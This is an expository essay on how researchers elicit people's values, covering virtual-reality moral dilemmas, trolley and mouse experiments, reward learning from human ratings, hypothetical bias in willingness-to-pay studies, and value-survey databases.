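If Ruth pushes the man, the researchers would record a utilitarian act, but she may not endorse it. Of the 26 people who pushed in the experiment by Terbeck and colleagues, seven thought afterwards that they had made the wrong choice, compared with one of the 34 who did nothing. Some people in virtual reality attributed their choice to error or impulse, which nobody did on paper. Only half of those who had been on the virtual bridge said they would do the same in real life.

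Doing nothing is ambiguous too. Ruth may refuse to kill, or she may still be thinking when the ten seconds end. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving experiment that gave people only two seconds. When the choice was between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, 43 per cent hit the one. In another version the second lane was empty, but 37.5 per cent failed to avoid the five. These drivers had too little time to steer or didn't look at the other lane, so their collisions don't show that they preferred killing five people to killing none. Researchers need a control like the empty lane before they infer a value from a collision.

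Patil and colleagues had such a control condition. In some of their scenarios, participants chose between one person and some empty boxes, and everyone saved the person. This makes it more likely that participants understood the simulation's controls and had time to use them.

Participants know that nobody dies in these simulations, which probably affects some acts more than others. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, drivers in one experiment refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios even when they knew that they would die themselves, while nobody sacrificed themselves in a different experiment. Participants lose nothing by giving up a simulated life, so neither result is a good guide to how many people would sacrifice themselves in real life. Experiments with real money or real harm are a better test of how closely people's conduct matches their words.

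A vivid scene can also bring out motives that people wouldn't defend. Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Would you do it?*, used virtual reality for the "Mad Bomber" dilemma, in which participants decide whether to torture a terrorist to find out where he hid bombs. When the story described him as plotting another attack, people in virtual reality used physical torture far more than people who read the same story. The researchers conclude that virtual reality amplifies the desire for retribution and the tendency to spare the young. They still suggest that such data could train AI systems to make ethical decisions. That seems premature to me, since a system trained on those acts would learn the vengefulness too.

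Critics often fault these experiments for poor realism. Pucci and Gagliardi report complaints that participants aren't told why they are on the bridge, and that the idea of pushing comes from a voice outside the scene. In the dilemmas of Patil and colleagues, people hovered above the railway and went through eight scenes in quick succession, much as in a video game. But in a more realistic simulation, a participant might really feel that she had killed a man and suffer lasting harm. *Hit by the Virtual Trolley* (2022) discusses when such experiments themselves become unethical.

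Few developers check whether behaviour in their simulation matches behaviour outside it. Neveu, Salles and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment*, describe one such check, in which 62 adolescents reasoned about social conflicts in virtual reality. Those with higher moral reasoning scores tended to score higher for helpful behaviour on a questionnaire. The check therefore relies on the kind of measure that simulations are supposed to improve on.

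Researchers can study many questions without a headset. The psychologist Domurat argues that immersion helps only when the viewpoint, the emotions or the social setting is part of the decision under study. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a comparison of traffic dilemmas in which people favoured the young over the old and women over men, whether they read about the victims or saw them in virtual reality. Ruth's council could probably use a form to find out how she would divide a budget.

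### A series of acts

Researchers can check their inferences by looking at a series of choices. If Ruth refuses the factory's permit in the fourth year of the mayor game, she may care about fish, or she may dislike the factory's owner. If she also turns down a profitable campsite beside the spawning grounds, the first explanation becomes more likely. But players soon face different questions. A player who signed the permit may have no fish left to protect by the time the campsite comes up, so researchers can learn little from her approval of the campsite about how much she values fish.

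*TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019) describes free software, built on the driving simulator CARLA, that puts participants through a series of driving dilemmas. The participant sits in a car that accelerates by itself, and she can only swerve left or right. Experimenters can add invisible barriers so that she has to hit one group of victims or another. The program stores what she hit, including details such as the victims' age and gender and whether anyone was pregnant or disabled, and then starts the next dilemma.

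The developers planned to infer values from these records by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the goals that best explain the observed behaviour. If drivers kept swerving away from one child and into two adults, the method would give a child more than twice the weight of an adult. The paper leaves this step for future work and reports no data from participants. The software also fails to record some refusals. If the driver hits something that isn't on the list of targets, the program resets the car's direction and waits for another collision. The results therefore don't show that a driver chose to crash into a wall unless the experimenter had listed the wall as a target.

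Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment by other researchers in which 105 people drove a virtual car towards pairs of obstacles, including objects, animals and humans. A model that gave each obstacle a single fixed value, or weight, predicted their choices well, though the choices became less consistent under time pressure.

*Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation* (Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which the player flies a rescue drone over a burning city. In one dilemma, she chooses between a building with many people and one with few. In another, she can save people from a building that stores fireworks, at the risk of damaging the drone. In the third, the fire is in a restricted area, such as an airport, and she must decide whether to enter. The game counts these choices towards utilitarianism, the virtue of bravery, and respect for rules, then shows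 the player how closely she matched each kind of ethics.

This scoring assumes that each choice has one motive. A player who flies into the fireworks store may think that lives matter more than a drone, which is a utilitarian reason. It is also doubtful whether risking a drone takes any bravery. Deshmukh and colleagues had not yet validated the game with users when they presented it, but planned to do so and to compare it with questionnaires. Asking players why they made each choice would be a useful part of that test.

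### Voting on the rules of a small economy

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied which rules people want, whereas the drone game has players accept the rules. Participants played an investment game in groups of four. Each player received some coins, often with one player getting more than the others, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how it was shared. After playing under two different rules, the players voted for the one they preferred.

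Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and puts 5 into a shared fund, while three players start with 2 coins each and put in everything. The fund's 11 coins then grow by 60 per cent to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. A rule that returns each player's own contribution with its growth gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. A third rule divides the fund in proportion to the share of their coins each player gave, which was half for the rich player and all for the others, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others about 5.0 each.

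Koster and colleagues recorded what people contributed and how they voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. A computer then tried many rules on the simulated players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. New groups of people then played under the resulting rule and under rules that humans had designed, including the three above. The majority preferred the computer's rule, which partly compensated players who had started with less and gave little back to those who contributed only a small share of what they had.

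The votes may reflect self-interest rather than a view of what is fair. In the example, the three poorer players earn most under the third rule, so they would vote for it even if they cared only about themselves. With three poor players and one rich one, a system designed to win votes can do so by favouring the three. The researchers warn that such a system could neglect a minority. The players' unequal starts were also a matter of luck, and they played only a few rounds for a few coins. People may feel differently about taking money from someone who believes she earned it.

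### Rating and correcting a simulated agent

People can also reveal what they value by judging behaviour they only watch. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), Siddharth Reddy and colleagues propose a method for teaching an agent what to avoid before it acts in the real world. A computer learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then uses these predictions to generate short sequences of behaviour, such as a car leaving the road, and a person labels them as good, neutral or unsafe. The computer uses the labels to learn a reward model, which predicts how the person would rate behaviour she hasn't seen. The agent then plans actions that the model predicts she would rate highly.

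The method saves the person effort by choosing which sequences to show. The computer trains several reward models on the same labels and looks for behaviour that they rate differently, because labelling it will settle the disagreement. It also looks for behaviour that the models rate very highly. If they have wrongly learned that cutting across the grass is excellent driving, the person will soon see this sequence and can mark it down.

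Reddy and colleagues tested this on tasks that included a simple navigation problem and a racing game, and it worked better than earlier methods. They used simulated users, whose labels came from a known goal. This is a sensible way to check whether the computer can recover a goal, but it leaves out the inconsistency of real people. Matthew Rahtz and colleagues later used human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent had to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, and it behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard methods. Both projects used tasks with a fairly clear goal, on which people have little reason to disagree.

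A correction can carry more information than a rating, because the person also indicates what the agent should have done. Say a simulated dredging boat passes 2 metres from some nests, and Ruth drags its route to 10 metres away, which adds three minutes to the trip. A simple learning rule changes the weights w in proportion to the difference between the two routes:

new w = old w + α × (features of corrected route − features of original route),

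where α sets the size of the step. Here the features are distance from the nests and minutes of travel, and their differences are +8 and +3. The weight for distance goes up. The weight for minutes also goes up, so the computer would begin to treat a longer trip as an advantage, unless the designers have told it that time is a cost or later corrections put this right. It also can't learn about anything missing from the list of features. If Ruth moved the boat because of the noise near the houses, the computer would still credit the nests.

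Rating an agent also differs from acting oneself. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 15 people faced accidents both as drivers and as passengers of a self-driving car. The participants felt more responsible when they drove. Ruth might push the man herself but mark down a robot that did the same. For deciding how robots should behave, her rating may be more relevant evidence than her action.

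### Proposals for exploring simulated futures

Contributors to online AI safety forums have suggested going much further by letting people explore and change simulated futures. Ruth might walk through her town as it could be in thirty years, undo the decision to build the factory, and see what follows. A computer would record what she changed and which version she finally preferred. No experiments have tested these proposals.

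Simulations address a weakness of surveys, which is that people often can't picture the results of a policy. But a participant's choices would depend on the simulation's forecast. If the programmers assumed that fish return five years after a factory closes, she might close it, and if they assumed fifty years, she might not, even though her values could be the same in both cases. Being able to undo everything would also change what her actions mean, because she might flood a town just to see what happens. Researchers could let her explore freely before asking her to commit to one version, and they could rerun her choices under different forecasts to see which ones she keeps.

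## Do people do what they say?

Deaths in simulations aren't real, and most surveys don't involve actual payment, so researchers also study choices with real consequences. Most of this research concerns money, because it is easy to make people actually pay and to express the gap between what they say they would pay and what they do pay as a ratio.

### What people say they would pay

In a typical experiment, researchers ask one group what they would pay for something, such as a jar of honey, and offer it for sale to another group. Many researchers use a lottery to get honest prices from the second group. Each person states the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price has to buy the honey at the drawn price, and nobody else may buy it.

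Suppose the honey is worth $6 to Ruth. If she says $8 and the drawn price is $7, she has to pay more than the honey is worth to her. If she says $4 and the drawn price is $5, she misses a bargain. She avoids both by saying $6.

People who don't have to pay usually name higher prices than people who do, but the size of this gap, called hypothetical bias, varies widely. In the 1970s and 1980s, Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein repeatedly found that people overstated what they would pay for hunting permits. Another team found no gap for pints of strawberries, but two economists who re-examined the data put the average overstatement at 58 per cent.

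Several meta-analyses have pooled such experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) covers 28 studies in which researchers asked for the hypothetical and the real sum in the same way. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covers 131 studies, and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 87. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers 77 studies of things that people buy for themselves, and leaves out public goods such as clean rivers.

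| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average ratio of stated to real sum | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | almost 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 1.21 | – |

The averages differ mainly because a few experiments produced very large gaps. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, the ten largest of the 83 ratios average 10.3, with a maximum of 25, and the other 73 average 1.54. Half of all the ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.50, so in many experiments people paid roughly what they had said they would, and in some they paid more.

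With data like these, the average ratio depends on the averaging method and on which experiments are included. For example, three experiments with ratios of 1, 1 and 8 have an ordinary average of 3.3 and a median of 1. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of large values and would give 2 in this example. They also dropped two outliers, with ratios of about eight and nine. Atozou and colleagues included experiments in which researchers had already tried to reduce the bias. The average ratio was 1.42 in those experiments and 2.52 in the rest.

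Schmidt and Bijmolt define their measure as the natural logarithm of the ratio, but the values they print for the two outliers, 0.9079 and 0.9582, are logarithms to base 10. If they calculated the other 115 values in the same way, the average overstatement would be about 54 per cent instead of 21. The slip may affect only the two outliers, but it makes the 21 per cent figure less reliable, and the medians of 1.35 and 1.41 are a better guide to a typical experiment.

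The teams agree even less about what causes the bias. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but nearly all the students took part in group settings such as classrooms, so the setting may explain the difference. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less bias among students, and Penn and Hu found no clear difference. Three of the six earlier meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues compare found less bias for private goods than for public ones, and one found more.

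The evidence on choice experiments is also mixed. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that, for everyday goods, people overstate what they would pay by 9 per cent when researchers ask for a price and by 19 per cent when researchers infer it from choices. (The puzzle about logarithms affects these percentages too, but not which method did better.) Many marketing researchers expect the opposite, that people answer more realistically when they choose between products than when they state a price. Murphy and colleagues did find less bias with choice-based methods, but they counted yes-or-no questions at a single price as choices, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt counted them as direct questions.

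### Why one correction doesn't fit every answer

A council could divide every stated sum by a standard factor, but the choice of factor can change its decision. Murphy and colleagues mention a factor of two from the American ocean agency NOAA. Suppose the town's residents say they would pay $40 a year on average for the river, and the project costs $20 per household. Dividing by the average ratio of 2.60 gives about $15, so the project isn't worth its cost, but dividing by the median of 1.35 gives about $30, so it is.

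The bias also seems to grow with the sum. Murphy and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(real) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × (ln(stated))².

The equation predicts that people who state $7.18 will pay $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, and that people who state $26.55 will pay $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. The exact figures are doubtful, because the researchers also say the ratio is essentially one for a stated $10, where the equation gives about two. Part of the rise in the ratio may also be a statistical artifact, because an experiment in which people happen to exaggerate wildly will have both a large stated sum and a large ratio, even if expensive things don't make people exaggerate more.

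Dividing every stated amount by the same number also keeps the options in the same order, even if that order is wrong. Suppose residents say they would pay $40 for the river and $30 for lower hospital charges, but would actually pay $16 and $25. The river would still rank first after the division, although residents would pay more for lower hospital charges. To correct the order, the council would need to know how much people overstate for each project, but it can't sell them a clean river to see what they would actually pay.

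The "real" sums are imperfect too. In Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, Wuyang Hu points out that these sums come from experiments, such as a classroom made to look like a shop. Participants sometimes know they are being watched, so he thinks even a twofold gap could be an underestimate.

### Money against someone else's pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people live up to their principles by making them choose between their own gain and another person's pain. The researchers gave each of 20 participants in Cambridge £20 and told them that a second volunteer would receive a series of electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 stopped it. At the end, a random draw would multiply any remaining money by up to ten,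 so someone who kept everything could leave with £200.

The participants met the other volunteer, who was actually working with the researchers, and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched each shock on a video link, which showed footage the researchers had filmed beforehand. A separate group of 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

On average, the readers said they would keep £1.53, while the people who faced the choice kept £12.52. Only 7 per cent of the readers said they would keep any money at the other person's expense, but everyone in the real version kept some. When the researchers described both versions to 88 other people, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm when the shocks were real.

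The comparison is slightly uneven because the readers answered one question about the whole £20, whereas the others made 20 decisions. Someone who stopped nearly every shock but kept a few pence once would therefore count as having kept money. This could explain why nobody gave up everything, but it could hardly explain a difference of £11.

The researchers then made the imaginary version more detailed in steps. Some people read a longer description, and others worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. A final group also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each step, and in the final version they kept about as much as people had with real money.

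This result suggests that much of the gap came from the short description, which stated the moral principle clearly but gave people little sense of being in the room with £20 to lose. The result is harder to explain if people give generous answers because they have no real money at stake, since the money in the final version was also imaginary. But the final version had only 15 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between imaginary and real money.

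### Wrong on average, or wrong about Ruth?

FeldmanHall and colleagues compared two groups, so they can't tell whether any particular person broke their word. Answers can be wrong on average and still predict what each person will do. If everyone gives a charity exactly half of what they promised, the promised total is twice the actual one, but anyone who knows about the halving can predict each donation perfectly. Answers can also be exactly right on average without helping to predict what any individual will do. Suppose 50 of 100 people say they would help a stranger, and 50 do help, but those who help are no more likely than the others to have said they would.

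A council that wants a total for the whole town needs the average to be right. Anyone who stores Ruth's answers to represent her needs them to predict what she herself does. Researchers can test this only by questioning and observing the same people.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared what students in Ghent said about moral dilemmas with what they did when faced with one. The students first read ten written dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several, and rated how appropriate the sacrifice was on a five-point scale. One to two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the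 shock to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks.

Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. Another 83 students only read about the mice, and 66 per cent of them said they would press it. Students who faced the choice were therefore more likely to save the larger number, as were people who faced the footbridge dilemma in virtual reality.

The written dilemmas predicted individual choices poorly. For students who read about the mice, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of choosing to press by 2.14, enough to raise a 67 per cent chance to 81 per cent. For students who faced the cages, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Questionnaires about empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict who pressed the button either. However, students who had favoured sacrifice on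 paper pressed it faster, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable.

### What the critics said

Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt objected that the researchers had found a significant link in one group and none in the other, but had not shown that the two links differed. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference, it wasn't significant.

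The 1.35 for the real mice has a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 for the imaginary ones. Only about 30 students did not press the button, so there were few refusals for any questionnaire to predict. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that their study was too small to settle whether the links differ, and call it a missed opportunity. But they maintain that it was large enough to detect a link with real behaviour as strong as the one they found with imaginary mice.

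A more basic limit is that the students who faced the cages had never said what they would do about the mice. They had rated dilemmas about killing people, so the experiment tests whether a general moral outlook predicts one unusual act, not whether people do what they say they will. Asking the students about the mice a few weeks beforehand would have tested that directly, but it might have given the experiment away.

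In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford doubt that the students believed in the shocks at all. During the debriefing, students rated how sure they had been that no shock would come, and the average was 55 per cent. An experimenter also told them then that the mice were unharmed, so hindsight may have raised this figure. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable and that leaving out the most sceptical ones didn't change the results. Some doubt remains, because a student who thought the machine was probably switched off may have pressed the button with less concern than one who was sure it worked.

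Two other criticisms concern what the dilemmas are for. Michał Białek and colleagues note that few people ever face such a choice but everyone judges those who do, so answers about imaginary cases are still worth having. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argue that psychologists use the dilemmas mainly to learn why people judge one case differently from another, and that this doesn't require the answers to show how one person differs from another. Both points seem right, but they don't help someone who wants to store an answer as a record of how a person would act.

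### Meals for children in Uganda

Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford had also done experiments of their own, without deception, using meals that a donation would pay for at an orphanage in Uganda. Five children were about to lose a meal, and participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. Their decision determined which children really ate.

With the meals, people were less willing to act when the choice was real. Among British participants, 91 per cent of those who considered an imaginary version said they would click the switch, and 80 per cent of those who faced the real one did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73 and 49 per cent. With the mice, the share who acted was 18 points higher in the real version, so using that result to correct answers about the meals would make them less accurate.

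The British and Chinese groups were also further apart in the real version (31 points) than in the imaginary one (18 points). Subtracting the same number of points from both groups' answers would therefore understate the cultural difference.

In their reply, Bostyn and Roets argue that the two experiments aren't equivalent. The children would have had no extra meals without the research, so a participant took away a benefit instead of causing pain. The effects also came weeks later and on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room. These differences could explain the opposite results, but the experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which of them matters.

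Gold and colleagues later asked people to judge the real meal dilemma as well as act in it. To intervene, participants clicked a switch in one version and, in another modelled on the footbridge dilemma, dragged a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Fewer people thought dragging the photograph was permissible than clicking the switch, but the number who did it was not significantly different. Even so, people's judgements about whether the act was right were related to what they did. This is some evidence that people's answers predict what they do when the question is about the act itself.

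### The trouble with judging words by deeds

So far, people's answers have been judged against their real behavior, and any gap has been treated as an error in the answer. That is reasonable for predicting what people will pay or do, but if the question is what they value, it is less clear whether the answer or the behavior is wrong.

Suppose Ruth says the river is worth $200 a year to her but gives the river trust only $10. She might have exaggerated. She might also have medical bills, or have set up the donation years ago and never thought about it again. Perhaps she would rather support a tax, which her neighbours would have to pay too, but nobody has offered her one. Her conduct reflects her values together with her income, habits, mistakes and available options.

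Income is a particular problem because it affects the size of the hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected a larger gap for expensive products, since hypothetical spending isn't limited by a budget, and found weak evidence for one. Someone who says she would pay $200 and then can't afford it has predicted her behavior wrongly, but she may still have accurately reported how much she cares. If a council relied on real payments alone, a rich resident's mild interest in the river could count for more than Ruth's passion for it.

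Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this difficulty into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things: a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions, including any errors she makes on the way. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, where

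p(R) = π.

Suppose Ruth passes the river trust's collection box every morning and never puts anything in. Many pairs of wants and planners produce this behaviour:

| What Ruth wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To keep her money | She does what serves her wants best |
| To give to the river | She always does what serves her wants worst |
| Anything at all | She walks to work by habit and never notices the box |

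All three fit every morning observed so far, and they would fit another thousand equally well. The second is absurd, but the observations don't rule it out. The same problem arises with any behaviour, because an observer can invent a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly that, or a person who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't help here. The explanation "She wants to do whatever she does, and plans perfectly" is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is always among the simplest. A true account of a person, including her actual values and weaknesses, would probably be much longer, so a preference for simplicity would tend to favour the wrong answer.

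They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observers can't get these assumptions from behaviour, however much of it they see. People make such assumptions constantly. If Ruth drops her shopping, her neighbour assumes that she did it by accident, not because she wanted to.

The observer can ask Ruth why she never gives, but her reply is also behaviour, and treating it as evidence of what she wants requires assuming that people usually know and report their reasons. That assumption is modest, and researchers can partly check it. If Ruth says that she never noticed the box, they can put a bright sign on it and see whether she starts giving. None of this is a reason to ignore conduct, but researchers can't use conduct to correct what people say unless somebody first decides which acts to trust.

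### Values behind a government's spending

The same problem arises when researchers infer an institution's values from its decisions. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, tries to do this for Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave money to poor families. Officials who put one household ahead of another may care more about that household, or may think the money will do more good there.

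To separate these, the researchers estimated how much each kind of household gained from the programme. Imagine that a payment improves life by 10 units in one household and by 5 in another, and that the programme ranks the two equally. If officials rank households by benefit multiplied by a weight w, then

10 × w₁ = 5 × w₂,

so the first household has half the weight of the second. An equal ranking can therefore imply unequal concern.

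Progresa gave priority to indigenous households, but that alone isn't evidence of special concern, because these households also gained more from the payments. After accounting for the larger gains, the researchers found that the programme implicitly gave indigenous households less weight than other households.

This is useful for auditing a policy, since a government can ask whether it meant to apply such weights. As a measure of what officials valued, it has the weakness that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The officials chose the families before anyone could measure who would gain most. If they wrongly expected everyone to gain equally, the same list of families would imply that they cared more about indigenous households. The list alone can't show whether officials gave some households a low weight or misjudged how much those households would gain.

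Surveying residents would provide information that the list lacks, because researchers can ask directly how much a given improvement should count for different families. If residents give indigenous households more weight than the programme did, the government has a reason to review the policy, but this wouldn't show that the officials were indifferent to those households.

### Warning people about the bias

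Researchers have three common ways of reducing hypothetical bias. In the simplest, known as "cheap talk", they use a script to tell respondents that people often overstate what they would pay and to ask them not to. Crane reports that, in Penn and Hu's data, such scripts cut the difference between stated and real sums by 41 per cent.

Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019) reach a similar estimate in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an earlier version of their meta-analysis. Their coefficient for cheap talk is −0.285 on a logarithmic scale, so a script multiplies the ratio of stated to actual payment by exp(−0.285), or 0.75. If people would otherwise state twice what they pay, they state 1.5 times what they pay after the warning, so about half of the excess disappears.

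A script can't affect only the people who exaggerate, though. If Ruth has thought carefully and really would pay $40, a warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay may lead her to write $30. The total for the town could become more accurate even though her own recorded answer is now wrong.

### Counting only the people who are sure

Another approach is to ask respondents how certain they are of their answer and to count an uncertain yes as a no. This removed 99 per cent of the difference in Penn and Hu's data. The corresponding coefficient from Atozou and colleagues is −0.644, which multiplies the ratio by 0.53, so a ratio of 2 becomes 1.05.

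These results look almost too good, and part of the reason may be that researchers choose how much certainty to require. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would pay $25 for the river. On a ten-point scale, 20 of them rate their certainty at 10, 10 at 9, 10 at 8, and the rest lower. If 30 people in a comparable group really pay, a cut-off of 9 matches exactly, while a cut-off of 8 predicts 40 payers and a cut-off of 10 predicts 20. A researcher who has seen the real payments can pick the right cut-off, but a council asking about a river has no real payments to check against.

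The correction can also be too large. If people overstate by only 35 per cent, as in the median experiment of Murphy and colleagues, multiplying their answers by 0.53 would make the council underestimate what they would pay by almost 30 per cent.

If 30 people say they are sure they would pay and 30 people do pay, they may not be the same 30. Some who were sure may change their minds, and some who were hesitant may pay. Certainty ratings could be very useful for predicting what individuals will do, but to show this, researchers would have to follow the same people from the question to the payment.

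### Making the answer count

The third method is to convince respondents that their answers matter. Crane reports that stressing the importance and value of honest answers removed 95 per cent of the difference. Economists often use "consequentiality" in a stronger sense, to mean that the respondent believes her answer could affect the decision and what she has to pay, as in contingent valuation votes on a tax.

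There is less evidence for this method than the 95 per cent suggests. Of the roughly 460 observations Atozou and colleagues collected, only 17 used an explicit question about consequences, while 79 used cheap talk. A council also can't use the method honestly unless it intends to let the answers influence its decision. If it has already decided to lower the hospital charges, telling Ruth that her answer could save the river would be a lie, and residents who found out would have less reason to take the next survey seriously.

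Taken together, the remedies clearly help in experiments. Murphy and colleagues looked at nine studies that reported results both with and without a remedy. With the remedy, the average ratio fell from 5.42 to 1.59 and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. But the initial gaps in these studies were about twice the average for all 28, and remedies have less to correct when people's answers are already nearly accurate.

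The remedies may also work less well for public goods, where councils need them most. In one of Atozou and colleagues' models, they reduced the ratio by 36 per cent for private goods and by 23 per cent for public ones. The evidence for this difference is weak because the standard error is more than half the estimate.

### Combining answers with real choices

Researchers can ask a large sample a hypothetical question, have a smaller sample make the same choice for real, and use the real choices to correct the hypothetical answers. Murphy and colleagues mention a team led by John Fox that used laboratory auctions to adjust the results of a survey in this way. This is better than borrowing an average correction from experiments with other goods, such as strawberries and hunting permits, because both samples answer about the same product.

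Researchers can check the stated value of something that nobody can sell by finding a part of it that people already pay for. In a choice experiment for the regional government that wants to plant a forest, people might say they would pay 10 euros a year for a footpath and 20 euros for an extra 1,000 hectares of trees. Suppose payment records from existing forests in the region show that visitors actually pay only 5 euros a year for access to a path. If people overstate the value of trees by the same factor, the extra trees are worth 10 euros a year.

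The visitors' payments show how people behave when they spend their own money, but not what a forest that doesn't exist yet is worth. The survey covers the new forest, but the sums people state in it may be too high.

The calculation still rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that people overstate what they would pay for paths and for trees by the same amount. They are used to paying for paths but have never paid for hectares of trees, so the amounts may differ. The second is that visitors are like the residents surveyed, but visitors like forests enough to go there, and some residents never will. The government could check the first assumption on a small scale, for example by asking some residents for a real contribution to planting one hectare and comparing it with what they had said they would give. If it links each person's statement to their payment, it can also find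 out whose answers were accurate, which comparing two averages can't show.

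## What do the databases hold, and how long do the answers stay valid?

The council needs to store more than Ruth's "yes" if it wants to compare her answer with what she later paid, or use it again next year. Suppose it asked 1,000 residents how they would vote on a tax for the river. A fairly complete record of Ruth's answer might look like this invented example.

| Field | Ruth's record | What nobody can do without it |
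|---|---|---|
| Person code | 0417 | Connect this answer to her later ones |
| Question and language | "Would you vote for a yearly tax of $25 per household to clean the river?", in English | Check whether another survey asked the same thing |
| Options offered | Yes, no, don't know | Tell a firm no from a no by someone who had no way to say "don't know" |
| Context | Online, after a leaflet about otters and a question on hospital charges | Allow for the effects of the leaflet and the earlier question |
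| Answer | Yes | Anything |
| Reason given | "The otters were here first" | Judge whether the answer also applies to the lake |
| Date | 4 May 2026 | Tell how old the answer is, or whether it came before a flood |
| Background | Woman, 52, chronic illness | Compare groups, or check the sample against the town |
| Sampling weight | 1.4 | Turn the sample's answers directly into an estimate for the town |
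| Consent | Council decisions about water, until 2031 | Know whether a new use is allowed |

The council can repair some gaps later, such as by recalculating a missing weight from the background data and a census. But nobody can reconstruct Ruth's reason, and after a year she may not remember it.

### The main stores

The largest database of stated values is the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the joint round of 2017 to 2022, in which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Most national samples are representative and have at least 1,200 people. The joint file includes only the questions that both surveys asked, so it has fewer questions than either survey alone.

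PRISM, from 2024, records how people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers, but the countries are unevenly represented. According to Agarwal and colleagues, over 40 per cent of the participants came from the United States and Britain, while nine people came from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. A newer collection, Community Alignment, includes about 3,500 people but covers only five countries. People may also prefer a chatbot's answer because it is clearer or shorter, so these ratings are indirect evidence of values.

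Psych-101 contains behaviour rather than opinions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced it as a collection of more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. Each entry is a transcript of a session, with codes for the participant and the experiment. The entries have no separate fields for age, country or date, so nobody could weight the data to represent a population. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that the participants were mostly educated Westerners from industrialised countries.

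Its successor, Psych-201, has 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) added details such as participants' age, nationality and questionnaire answers in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Many of the tasks in both collections have little to do with values, such as pressing a key to show whether "seaplane" is an English word.

The SocSci210 dataset, described in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), was assembled from 210 survey experiments on politics, psychology and economics. *Talk2AI* (2026) is much smaller but follows the same 770 people through four rounds of conversations with language models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model whose data combine questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Some of the respondents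 in those data are not real people.

| Store | People | Countries | Kind of evidence | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Values Surveys, joint round | 156,658 | 92 | Survey answers | 2017–2022 | Free |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | Ratings of chatbot answers | 2024 | Public |
| Community Alignment | about 3,500 | 5 | Ratings of chatbot answers | 2026 | Public |
| Psych-101 | 60,092 | Mostly Western | Choices in experiments | 2025 | Public, open licence |
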